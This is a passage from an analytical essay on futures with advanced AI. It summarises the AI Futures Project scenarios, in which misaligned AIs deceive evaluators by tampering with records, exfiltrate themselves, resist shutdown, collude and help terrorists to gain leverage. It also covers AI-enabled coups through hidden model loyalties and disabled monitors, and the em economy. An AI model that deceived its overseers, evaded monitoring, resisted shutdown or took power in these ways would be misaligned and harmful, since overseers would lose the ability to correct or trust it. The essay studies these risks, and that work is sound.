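Some people in recent online discussions go further and claim that close union is the only stable arrangement in which people still matter. They argue by ruling out the alternatives. If people and machines fight, one side wins. If people keep the machines as servants, or allow them only to give advice, competitors who grant their machines more freedom will get ahead. If a machine rules like a god, nothing stops it from eventually doing without people. That leaves a partnership in which neither side can function alone. The favourite precedent is the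 mitochondrion, which began as a free-living bacterium and now supplies energy to cells that cannot live without it.

The competition that rules out obedient servants would also put pressure on the partnership, because a hybrid that waits for its human half will be slower than a rival without one. Supporters suggest building in the dependence. For example, moving money or launching weapons could require approval from several systems that people supervise, or an AI's training could require regular human feedback. But a rival who removed those requirements would gain an advantage, so the partnership's stability would depend on someone enforcing them.

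Mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years, but they do not direct the cell, so they are not a very encouraging precedent for human control either. They have lost most of their ancestors' genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria have only 37 left.

It is harder to say whether a merged person would be in control. Someone who consults an assistant and can switch it off is clearly in control. But suppose the machine part starts with the same capacity as the brain, and its capacity doubles every year. After ten years, the brain would do about a thousandth of the thinking. People don't usually feel ruled by the unconscious parts of their brains, so this might not matter if the person still recognised the decisions as their own.

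If a company could update the machine part, it could change what its customers wanted. They might approve of the change afterwards, just as a dictator's subjects might approve of his rule if someone had designed them to. A right to remove the machine part would help at first. After decades of fusion, removal might feel like losing most of one's mind, and few people would use the right even if they had good reason to.

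Merging also changes who counts as human. If a tenth of the population merged and ran the world, humans would still be in control, provided that merged people counted as human. The other nine-tenths would be living in a post-human future with no power of their own. They might well be treated better than they would be by a machine with no human past, since many merged people would have unmodified parents and friends. Later generations of merged people would have less of this reason to be kind, because they might never have known anyone unmodified.

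## A few rival AIs that strike a bargain

Rival AIs of similar strength might divide the future between them instead of fighting over it. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has described such deals in unusual detail. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. The group wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind.

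They meant the story as a prediction, not a recommendation. But a story with so many steps is unlikely to come true in full, even if each step is plausible. The scenarios are more useful for examining assumptions. They specify what each company, government and AI wants and knows, so a reader can change one of these and ask what would happen instead.

### Two endings for AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads the AI race, with the Chinese company DeepCent about two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has developed its own aims, and it plans to build a successor that will serve it instead of the company. Researchers find signs of this, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

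In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. DeepCent's AI has also developed its own aims, and both AIs urge their governments to build more weapons. In 2029, the two countries make peace by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs designed together. The countries believe it will want everyone to flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it. People enjoy luxurious incomes and cures for most diseases until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 decides that they are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

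In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question copies of Agent-4 separately, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They then build AIs that reason in readable English, and use these to develop an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4. DeepCent's AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent's AI will also let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. A Consensus-1 enforces this deal too. People lose their jobs but have plenty of money, and can ask a superintelligence for honest advice on most subjects. A tiny group of executives and officials controls the AIs.

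Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, compare both endings to C. S. Lewis's idea of "conditioners", a generation with the power to shape all later ones as it pleases. The conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and the committee in the slowdown ending.

### Three companies, and an AI that resists

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to this story. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. Agent-4 also now resists when people try to shut it down. The new scenario further assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

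In early 2027, Chinese government hackers steal an OpenBrain model, and DeepCent turns it into Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in an internal code that people cannot read, which makes the models more capable. Elaris finds that the code makes cheating harder to catch, so it keeps its model's reasoning readable for now. Then a NeuroMorph model updates the drug-dispensing software at a group of hospitals. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die.

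After the deaths, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's new methods for inspecting models to train Elara-3, which reasons in the internal code but is still mostly aligned.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real aims, so in the autumn it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, secretly contacts the copy, and the two agree to work together. They mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's systems. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

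In the United States, a leaked memo reveals the researchers' suspicions about Agent-4. Elaris takes over NeuroMorph, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway and lets Elara-3 continue under strict controls. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to computers around the world.

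In November, Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries as protection against American domination. The United States responds by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help against them. It gains control of weapons in some countries, hides back doors in the military software of others, and works with terrorist groups to make viruses.

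Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect this chance to fall, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3.

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a large enough war to win, so they contact Elara-3 directly. They offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 will share the rest of the universe with them. After some bargaining, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

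### Why a deal beats a war

The bargain is clearly good for the misaligned pair. War would give them a 10% chance of everything, while the deal would give them 75% of space if it held. Even if they thought it had only a 50% chance of holding, and they would get nothing if it failed, their expected share would be 37.5%.

Elara-3's reasons for agreeing are much less obvious. If it has a 90% chance of winning a war and keeping all of space, accepting 25% gives it far less territory in expectation than fighting would. But a war would kill a great many people even if Elara-3 won. Like the people it represents, Elara-3 would also rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

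Suppose the whole of space is worth 1 to Elara-3's side and a quarter of it is worth *v*. If a war did no damage, the deal would be better than fighting only if *v* were above 0.9. If the war destroyed a fifth of the value of winning, *v* would need to be above 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Many people would probably put *v* that high, since a quarter of the stars in our galaxy alone comes to about six for every person alive. But somebody who thought four times as many stars would be four times as good would set *v* at 0.25, and should refuse the deal unless a war would destroy more than 72% of the value of winning.

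Agent-4 and Deep-2 have less reason to be cautious because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they value control of the universe enough to risk destruction for it. This lets them demand more than their strength would justify. The stronger AI gets a quarter of space here, compared with most of it in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

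Deals of this kind are worrying because they reward threats. Agent-4 would have had much less to bargain with if it had not helped terrorists make viruses. If AIs expect people to make concessions for peace, a hostile one has a reason to build as many weapons as it can before it starts to negotiate.

### Why promises are not enough

Agent-4 and Deep-2 could not rely on a promise from Elara-3, because it was about to become much stronger than they were. If it promised them 75% of space and could defeat them both at no risk a year later, keeping its word would mean giving up that space for nothing. Elara-3 might be honest enough to do it anyway, but the American government could retrain it or give it different orders. The other two AIs would therefore do better to fight at once, while they still had some chance of winning. The United States had a similar problem, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 could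 use a truce to finish a decisive weapon.

Cooperating remained the better choice for Agent-4 and Deep-2 because neither could ever seize power alone. Each would have liked to betray the other as soon as it could, so their alliance didn't depend on promises either.

For the first few months, the three AIs rely on measures that human inspectors can check. Governments switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so those chips can't be used to train new models. The economy suffers badly. Intelligence agencies search for hidden computers, and the United States uses mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from making more biological weapons.

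The AIs hope to keep the hidden computers below 5% of the total. The discussion of treaties in *AI 2027* suggests that 5% of the computing power could do AI research at about 5% of the usual speed, so a month's progress would take 20 months. That is tolerable for a while, but whoever was best at hiding chips would eventually gain the advantage, so the AIs need a more permanent arrangement.

### An enforcer that only machines can check

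They solve this by designing a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose goal is to enforce the treaty. Factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and these gradually replace the old ones. The first batch is ready by spring 2028, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. People can then turn their data centres back on, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress.

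Replacing chips also makes it harder for either power to break the treaty and win. Suppose two equal powers each have 100 units of computing power and have both replaced 30 of them. A power that broke the treaty would have 70 units on its side, against its own 30 replaced units and all 100 of its rival's. If the powers were unequal, the danger would last longer. A power with 150 units facing one with 100 could still hope to win until it had replaced a sixth of its chips, when each side would have 125. Until then, peace would depend on the inspectors and the severed cables.

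All of this requires each AI to know what Consensus-1 will do. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to its developer's instructions can also align it to a treaty. The three AIs understand machine minds well enough to design Consensus-1 together and check each other's work, though even they are not entirely confident that they have succeeded.

Governments are in a much weaker position. Their inspectors can count chips and check that the cables have been cut, but they can't tell what Consensus-1's goals are. Most governments think it will enforce an arms-control treaty and know nothing about the division of space. The White House knows about it only because Elara-3 reports the negotiations truthfully. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty. Many leaders therefore trust Consensus-1 for bad reasons. They are too easily fooled to insist on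 guarantees, and their main alternative is war.

### How three powers become one

Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips, the world again has a single power at the top. It can stop anyone from building a rival and it decides who may use which part of space, which makes it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But its job is narrow, and each of the three AIs can do what it likes with its own share. The scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because it protects them from their neighbours.

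Over the following decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave Earth and reshape other planets for their own purposes. Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States. People settle many galaxies, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them.

The author was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. This may mean that such rivals need a common enforcer, but the evidence is weak because he took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier story and admits that he may have lacked imagination.

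### What helped each side

The author lists two advantages for aligned AIs. They can tell the truth, while a false story is hard to keep consistent for ever. They can also expect human support if people work out which AIs to trust. Telling the truth does little to help Elara-3 in the October tests, because Agent-4 has already changed the evidence. Human support helps more, because it gives Elara-3 most of the American computing power and therefore the means to overtake its rivals.

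Misaligned AIs have an advantage wherever attacking is easier than defending, because developers train aligned AIs to avoid causing harm. Misaligned AIs can also act without asking anyone. Agent-4 can arm criminals to make itself useful to the police, while Elara-3 would either not consider such a plan or ask permission first. These advantages are greatest early on, and the author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

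Having several developers also affects the chance that any AI is aligned. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of aligning its best model, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeded and a 97% chance that at least one failed. The most likely result would be a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs, as in the story. But competition may lower each company's chance of success by making it hurry. The author acknowledges that he had Elaris succeed partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues are.

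### Doubts about the story

Kokotajlo likes the scenario but finds it a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar upheavals often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. He concedes that Agent-4 gave up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The scenario's author considers it plausible that the deal would collapse, and let it hold largely because that was easier to model.

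One reader objects that the story gives the public and the American government far too much credit. The reader cites polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and a survey in which only 28% of people knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. The reader thinks four deaths in a hospital would be forgotten within days, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. This objection matters because public anger helps bring about Agent-4's shutdown. Without it, Agent-4 might have stayed at OpenBrain and built its own successor, as it does in the race ending.

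Another reader would like the story to name real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently and might do so again if one of them were in the lead. Such differences matter in the story too, where much follows from one company's reluctance to use a kind of reasoning it couldn't read.

### What people controlled

Human control shrinks in steps, and at most of them people still appear to be making the decisions.

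| Stage | What people can still do | What they can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Decide which models to train, release or withdraw | Read the reasoning of two of the three leading American models |
| October 2027 | Shut down Agent-4 in American data centres | Tell from the tests which AI is honest, or know that China has a copy of Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Direct most of the world's AI computing power, and refuse to host Agent-4 | Remove Agent-4 from every computer, or trust their own weapons |
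| December 2027 | Accept or reject the treaty | Learn what it is really for, unless they are in the White House |
| From the end of 2028 | Govern Earth, with Elara-3's help | Take back three-quarters of space, or safely defy Consensus-1 |

In December, the White House alone made the last decision that could have changed the overall outcome. It could refuse the deal, but it relied on Elara-3 to understand the situation, and Elara-3 had already recommended making a deal. The Chinese government signed the same treaty without knowing that its own AI had betrayed it.

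People do fairly well in the end, because an AI that cares about them is one of the parties and the others have little interest in Earth. People's safety depends on Consensus-1 keeping to the treaty and Elara-3 staying loyal, not on Agent-4's goodwill, and they can't check either of these conditions for themselves.

### If the aligned AI is missing

In the race ending, two AIs strike the same kind of bargain, but neither is aligned. Despite their different aims, they avoid a war and design a trustworthy enforcer, which honors the agreement with both of them and kills everyone else. Commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo responded to the suggestion that people could protect themselves with loyal personal AIs. He stressed that nobody in that ending ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone.

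People without an aligned AI might still have something to bargain with. In the 2026 scenario, neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 has got into any country's nuclear command system, so governments could threaten enormous damage. But they would have to turn that threat into a lasting guarantee, enforced by a machine that only the AIs understood. Governments could keep their weapons until they understood the machine too, though the AIs would meanwhile be looking for a way round those weapons.

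### If the AIs cannot trust each other's design

The bargain would also change if the AIs could not check each other's work. Each would suspect the others, especially the most capable designer, of building a secret loyalty into Consensus-1. They might then have to live with inspectors and idle data centres for years, while the hidden computers slowly became more important. Or they could follow the example of Agent-4 and Deep-2 and become so entangled that none could win alone. That would work only while none of them was close to winning alone, but Elara-3 soon would be.

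People might be better off if a few rival AIs struck a bargain and it lasted. People would remain useful as inspectors, and they could still understand a treaty about chips and cables. But the risk of war would also be higher, because every side would have reason to strike before a rival's hidden research succeeded.

### A bargain between governments

In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, people make the deal before the machines can make it for them. The scenario is a recommendation this time, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would go on improving their AIs, but slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say people would use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread power widely, and would be able to reverse what they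 had done.

Governments could check this kind of deal because it covers physical objects, in this case chips. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The two countries could send every chip to data centres that both of them audit. No one would have to know what a superintelligence wanted, because nobody would be allowed to build one yet.

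Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that checking compliance is only part of the problem, because the two governments would also have to agree on who kept the lead and how to share the gains. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. If a deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. The AIs in the 2026 scenario agree on a much larger division within weeks, but they do it by hiding the terms from nearly everyone affected.

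## A few people who command the machines

A bargain between governments would leave open who gives the orders inside each one. A machine can be perfectly aligned with one person while everyone else has no control over it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this, with a committee of ten votes commanding obedient machines. A group that small could never have run a modern state without the help of many other people, but obedient machines could make that help unnecessary.

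### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler can personally guard a border, read everyone's letters and collect the taxes. In 1989, the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on many more informers. Any of them could have resigned, leaked a file or looked the other way. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, the leaders of a hard-line communist coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

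Refusing an order often doesn't stop it from being carried out. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese government found commanders who would. But a government that needs willing soldiers can't be sure of finding enough.

Plotters need helpers even before they have power, and any helper may reveal the plot. Suppose a plot requires 100 people, each with an independent 3% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 95%, compared with 14% if the plot requires five people.

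Machines could replace both the soldiers and the plotters in a coup. Robots have no relatives in the crowd, and the risk of standing trial if the coup fails would not deter them. A ruler whose machines also ran the factories would not have to fear a general strike. Citizens might gradually lose the influence they have as soldiers and workers even if nobody seized power, but a coup could remove it in a few months.

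### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a state.

The most open way for a leader to seize power is to replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him. A president might buy robot soldiers for ordinary military reasons and specify that they obey the chain of command, which he heads. He would have nothing to hide until he ordered them to commit a crime. Many armies expect human soldiers to refuse a plainly criminal order, but robots will refuse only if somebody has built them to.

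Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but secretly serves that person. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies and ministries would then install the compromised models themselves. The plotter might not need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed in their barracks.

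A small group could keep the strongest systems to itself. It could use them to plan a coup, break into military networks and design weapons before anyone else had comparable systems. Everyone else's machines might be completely honest but too weak to stop the group.

A head of state is in the best position to order loyal soldiers, while the head of an AI company can more easily plant a hidden loyalty or withhold a model. The three routes also work well together.

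### A company head who takes over quietly

Alex Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells such a story in detail for the AI Futures Project. He keeps the setting of *AI 2027* but assumes that alignment works, so the AIs end up with the goals their trainers intend. He also assumes that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its CEO is power-hungry. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who can't check a machine's goals will struggle to know whether its training has worked.

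In July 2027, the head of OpenBrain fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private access to a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. It tells him that a team of its copies could make all the company's AIs loyal to him if someone switched off certain monitors. In August, he pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks. The copies then use doctored data to train the next model, Agent-4, which appears to follow the company's rules but whose real goal is to serve him.

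The President sets up an oversight committee a few months later, when it is too late. Agent-4 talks ambitious members of the committee out of grabbing power and builds Agent-5, which is equally loyal to the head of OpenBrain. The government then hands Agent-5 the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals. Agent-5 plants back doors in the army's autonomous weapons, but the company head never has to use them. It writes his speeches, promotes flattering stories about him on social media and quietly sabotages his opponents. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election. Kastner compares the company head to a shogun, who held the real power in Japan while the emperor kept the title. People go on enjoying peace, new medicines and growing wealth.

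Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, if AIs do not take over themselves. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely, the overall chance would be 1.2% to 12%. Including takeovers by a small group would raise these figures. The team's estimates are guesses, and Kastner describes his story as one of a few that seem to him about equally likely.

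A sceptical commenter on the story accepts that a secretly loyal AI would help, but doubts that subtle manipulation could raise the odds of a dictatorship more than tenfold. A tenfold increase would turn a chance of one in a thousand into about one in a hundred. Reaching 20% would require a starting chance of about 2.4%, which the commenter would presumably think far too high for an ordinary company head. The commenter admits not knowing how hard it is to shift a country's politics through social media.

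A commanding lead is also doubtful at present. OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals when it absorbs them, much longer than the leading model usually stays ahead today. But a government could create a bigger lead by merging the companies.

The plotter could not tell a loyal AI from one that was only using him until it was too late. Kastner hopes this will deter people. If it doesn't, a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* expects plotters to make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the machines in order to seize power and could hardly ask other people to watch the machines. Some attempts at human dictatorship would therefore end with no human in charge.

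### Safeguards and the number of powers

Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government should be able to stop company insiders, and much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. He wants early transparency about what happens inside the companies, monitoring that even the boss can't tamper with, and published rules that also apply to the models a company uses internally. Other safeguards depend more on how many AI powers there are.

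One safeguard is to have several developers of similar strength. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival companies have both the expertise and the motive to expose a hidden loyalty. They also have to sell their best systems to stay competitive, which gives the public access to those systems. A single project would have neither check, and would probably work more closely with the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good.

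But several developers may race one another and neglect safety. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which is mostly about the dangers of a single project, concedes that many projects may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. More developers also mean more chances for one of them to build a machine with aims of its own. Merging the Western developers would end the race among them, though it might prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal American models. The merger would also create the position that a would-be dictator needs to capture.

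Shared oversight might keep a single project from having a single ruler. For example, legislators, judges and independent experts could all be required to approve changes to a model's training. Forethought doubts that such checks would be as robust as competition, because a project that had become powerful enough could simply ignore them. Overseers also need a way to discover the machine's goals. In Kastner's story, OpenBrain's rivals audit Agent-5 with their own AIs, but these are weaker and Agent-5 fools them. An auditor would probably need a machine about as capable as the one it was inspecting, and from a different developer, so effective oversight may require a second powerful AI project.

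The machines could refuse orders, as the KGB officers did in Moscow. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. According to Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, it compares Claude to a soldier who declines to fire on peaceful demonstrators, and says Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate concentration of power even if Anthropic asks. It also says Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development. A model could follow both rules by refusing to help with a coup while letting its developer retrain it, but the retrained model might not refuse. How well these rules protect against a coup therefore depends largely on who decides which oversight is appropriate.

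The constitution's values last only as long as the company wants them to. *Project Almira* raises the possibility that a new chief executive or a hostile buyer might not share them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the document does not say who may change it. If the whole government used one model, somebody who rewrote its rules would change the behaviour of every AI soldier and clerk. If the government used several models from different companies, that person would have to rewrite several sets of rules. But they might need only one obedient model to start with, so every developer would have to build models that refuse to help, and someone would have to enforce this.

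Refusal also conflicts with human control. A machine that could reliably refuse everyone, including an elected government, would hold power of its own, and people would rely on its judgement about which orders were lawful.

### Whether secure power makes people kinder

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd debates a writer called cousin_it and argues that a person with absolute power might turn out better than most people expect. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that powerful people have behaved badly largely because they were competing, since a king who lost his throne might also have been killed. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, and Herd expects decades of safety and honest advice to make most rulers more generous.

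Generosity would also take very little of the ruler's wealth. If the machines raised world output a thousandfold and the ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share ten times today's total output. Herd still thinks there is a 1 to 10% chance that the people most likely to gain control would be truly horrible rulers. He would prefer that nobody build such a machine yet, but he fears that giving everyone a machine that could invent new weapons would be worse.

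No ruler has ever had the security Herd describes, so history offers only partial tests. cousin_it's main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents in the Congo forced people to gather rubber and caused a great many deaths. The Congolese could threaten him far less than the Belgians could. Herd answers that Leopold wanted money, and a ruler whose machines could make anything would have no need to exploit anyone. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, though it did want their land.

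Mao Zedong's cruelty is harder to explain by greed. He had no serious rival in 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and continued the policy during a famine that killed tens of millions. Flattering officials had hidden the scale of the disaster from him, and Herd is right that a truthful machine would not have. But Peng had told him the truth, and Mao treated it as an attack. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd concedes that rulers may order their machines to flatter them. cousin_it expects them to, and cites the American government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI.

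Qatar is a more encouraging case. Gas revenue funds the state, so its rulers need little from their citizens, who pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care. But only about a tenth of residents are citizens. Foreigners do most of the work, and until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatar's rulers have also had to worry about relatives and neighbouring states, so they were never secure in Herd's sense. Still, they have been generous mainly to the people they regard as their own, and cousin_it worries that a ruler with superintelligence might favour a select few, or design new creatures to favour instead.

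A reader of Herd's longer essay objects that people who hurt others for profit or pleasure are still doing evil. Abundance would remove most of the profit motive, but a ruler could still want sexual power, admiration or the victory of a religion. The ruler would also have to win power before becoming secure. Herd himself thinks competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, so the most important orders might come from someone still frightened of losing. If those orders locked in the new regime, any later improvement in the ruler's character might come too late.

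### Whether the people they rule can change course

A kind dictator and a benevolent machine could give people equally comfortable lives, but rebellion would probably be hopeless under either. A commenter on *A question I was thinking about the other evening* observes that even in the worst societies today, people could in theory rise up together, and that superhuman AI might remove this option whoever was in control.

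A human ruler is more likely than a machine to change his mind. He may listen to a friend, grow bored or have a religious conversion, while a machine built to preserve its values would resist such changes. He may also die, unless the machines have cured ageing. But his subjects can't choose when or how he changes. Leopold lost the Congo in 1908 because foreign campaigners and Belgian politicians took up the cause of the Congolese, whom he could safely ignore. A ruler of the whole world would face no foreign pressure.

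If several people shared control of the machines, they might quarrel. In the past, quarrels among rulers sometimes helped the public, because a faction that needed soldiers or votes had to offer something in return. A faction with its own robot army would need far less from the public, though it might still want to be popular.

Machines that obey a dictator could run elections, but he could cancel the result. A benevolent machine built to obey elections would give people a more secure vote, for as long as it kept that commitment.

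A dictator could also give power back. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI might share its models or hand them to political leaders, but the project would decide. A dictator who wanted to retire could order the machines to obey a parliament from then on. To give people lasting control, he would also have to order the machines to ignore him if he changed his mind.

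## Many competing minds

In a world of billions of competing minds, nobody has enough power to hand back, as a dictator could. Each mind has to accept the prices and wages it finds, and what happens depends largely on which kinds of mind can earn enough to cover their costs. Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of wasteful space settlement Bostrom cites, describes such a world in great detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He mostly uses standard economics to ask what would happen if software could do people's jobs.

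The workers in his book are emulations, or "ems", which have the memories and skills of the people they copy. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model of them on a computer. They could do this without knowing how thinking works, just as someone can copy a recording of a symphony without being able to read music. But they would need very fine scans, good models of brain cells and a lot of cheap computing power.

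### Why pay falls to the cost of running a copy

When lawyers are scarce today, their pay can stay high because training more takes years. With ems, a firm could train one lawyer and make a million copies. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and clients pay $64. Each new copy at first makes a profit of $63 an hour, so firms keep making more. If each doubling of the number of lawyers halves the fee, six doublings bring it down to $1.

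Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. Wages would fall even if most ems refused to work for so little, because one good lawyer willing to make millions of copies could fill the market for lawyers. Governments could keep wages up by restricting copying, but only if the restrictions applied worldwide, and enforcing them would take a lot of surveillance.

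Ems would be poor, but they would live in beautiful virtual surroundings and never be hungry or ill. They might work 12 hours a day. "Spurs", copies that do one short task and then end or retire, would do most of the work. Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying. To reassure readers, he points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived close to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), thought such attempts to calm readers consistently backfired.

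| | Hanson's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the economy to double | A month or less | About 15 years today |
| Typical speed of a mind | 1,000 times human speed | An em lives through a year in under nine hours |
| People copied in large numbers | About 1,000 | Each might have billions of copies |
| Length of the era | A year or two | 1,000 to 2,000 years, as a typical em experiences it |

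The figures for today's economy and the number of copies come from Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and he does not know what would follow the em era.

The em economy would double about once a month, but a month would feel like about 82 years to a typical em, roughly a human lifetime. Growth would therefore feel slower to ems than ours does to us, and only humans and other slow minds would find the pace bewildering.

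Hanson bases the doubling time on how quickly factories can produce their own weight in equipment, and on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. In another post for Econlib, Caplan objected that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson did not have. Three eras are few to base a trend on. But slower growth would not stop wages from falling, since copying a worker would still be much cheaper than raising and training one.

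Hanson also expected emulation to arrive when ordinary AI was less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, because AI software has advanced very quickly since 2016 and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about wages applies at least as well to AI agents, which people can copy without scanning anyone. His description of the new workers is less likely to fit AI agents, because emulations would remember being human and AI agents would not.

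### Who would have property to live on

In Hanson's world, all humans soon have to retire. The ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Humans can't earn wages, but they own a great deal when the era begins, and their wealth grows quickly. Hanson compares them to today's pensioners, whom younger people rarely kill or rob. He expects ems to be grateful to humans but not to respect them.

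He says humans would be rich collectively, which leaves out how the property is divided among them. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss that division in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They write that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Of the public shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorest half hold 1%.

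So far, wages have limited the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. A worker with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue that this would stop once robots could use the hammers. Owners could then keep adding robots and hammers together, and their share of all income would approach 100%.

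Hanson predicts the reverse, that a larger share of income will go to wages. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an em that earns $1.10 and pays $1 for hardware passes most of its wage on to the hardware's owner. A human with only labour to sell would be in the same position under either prediction.

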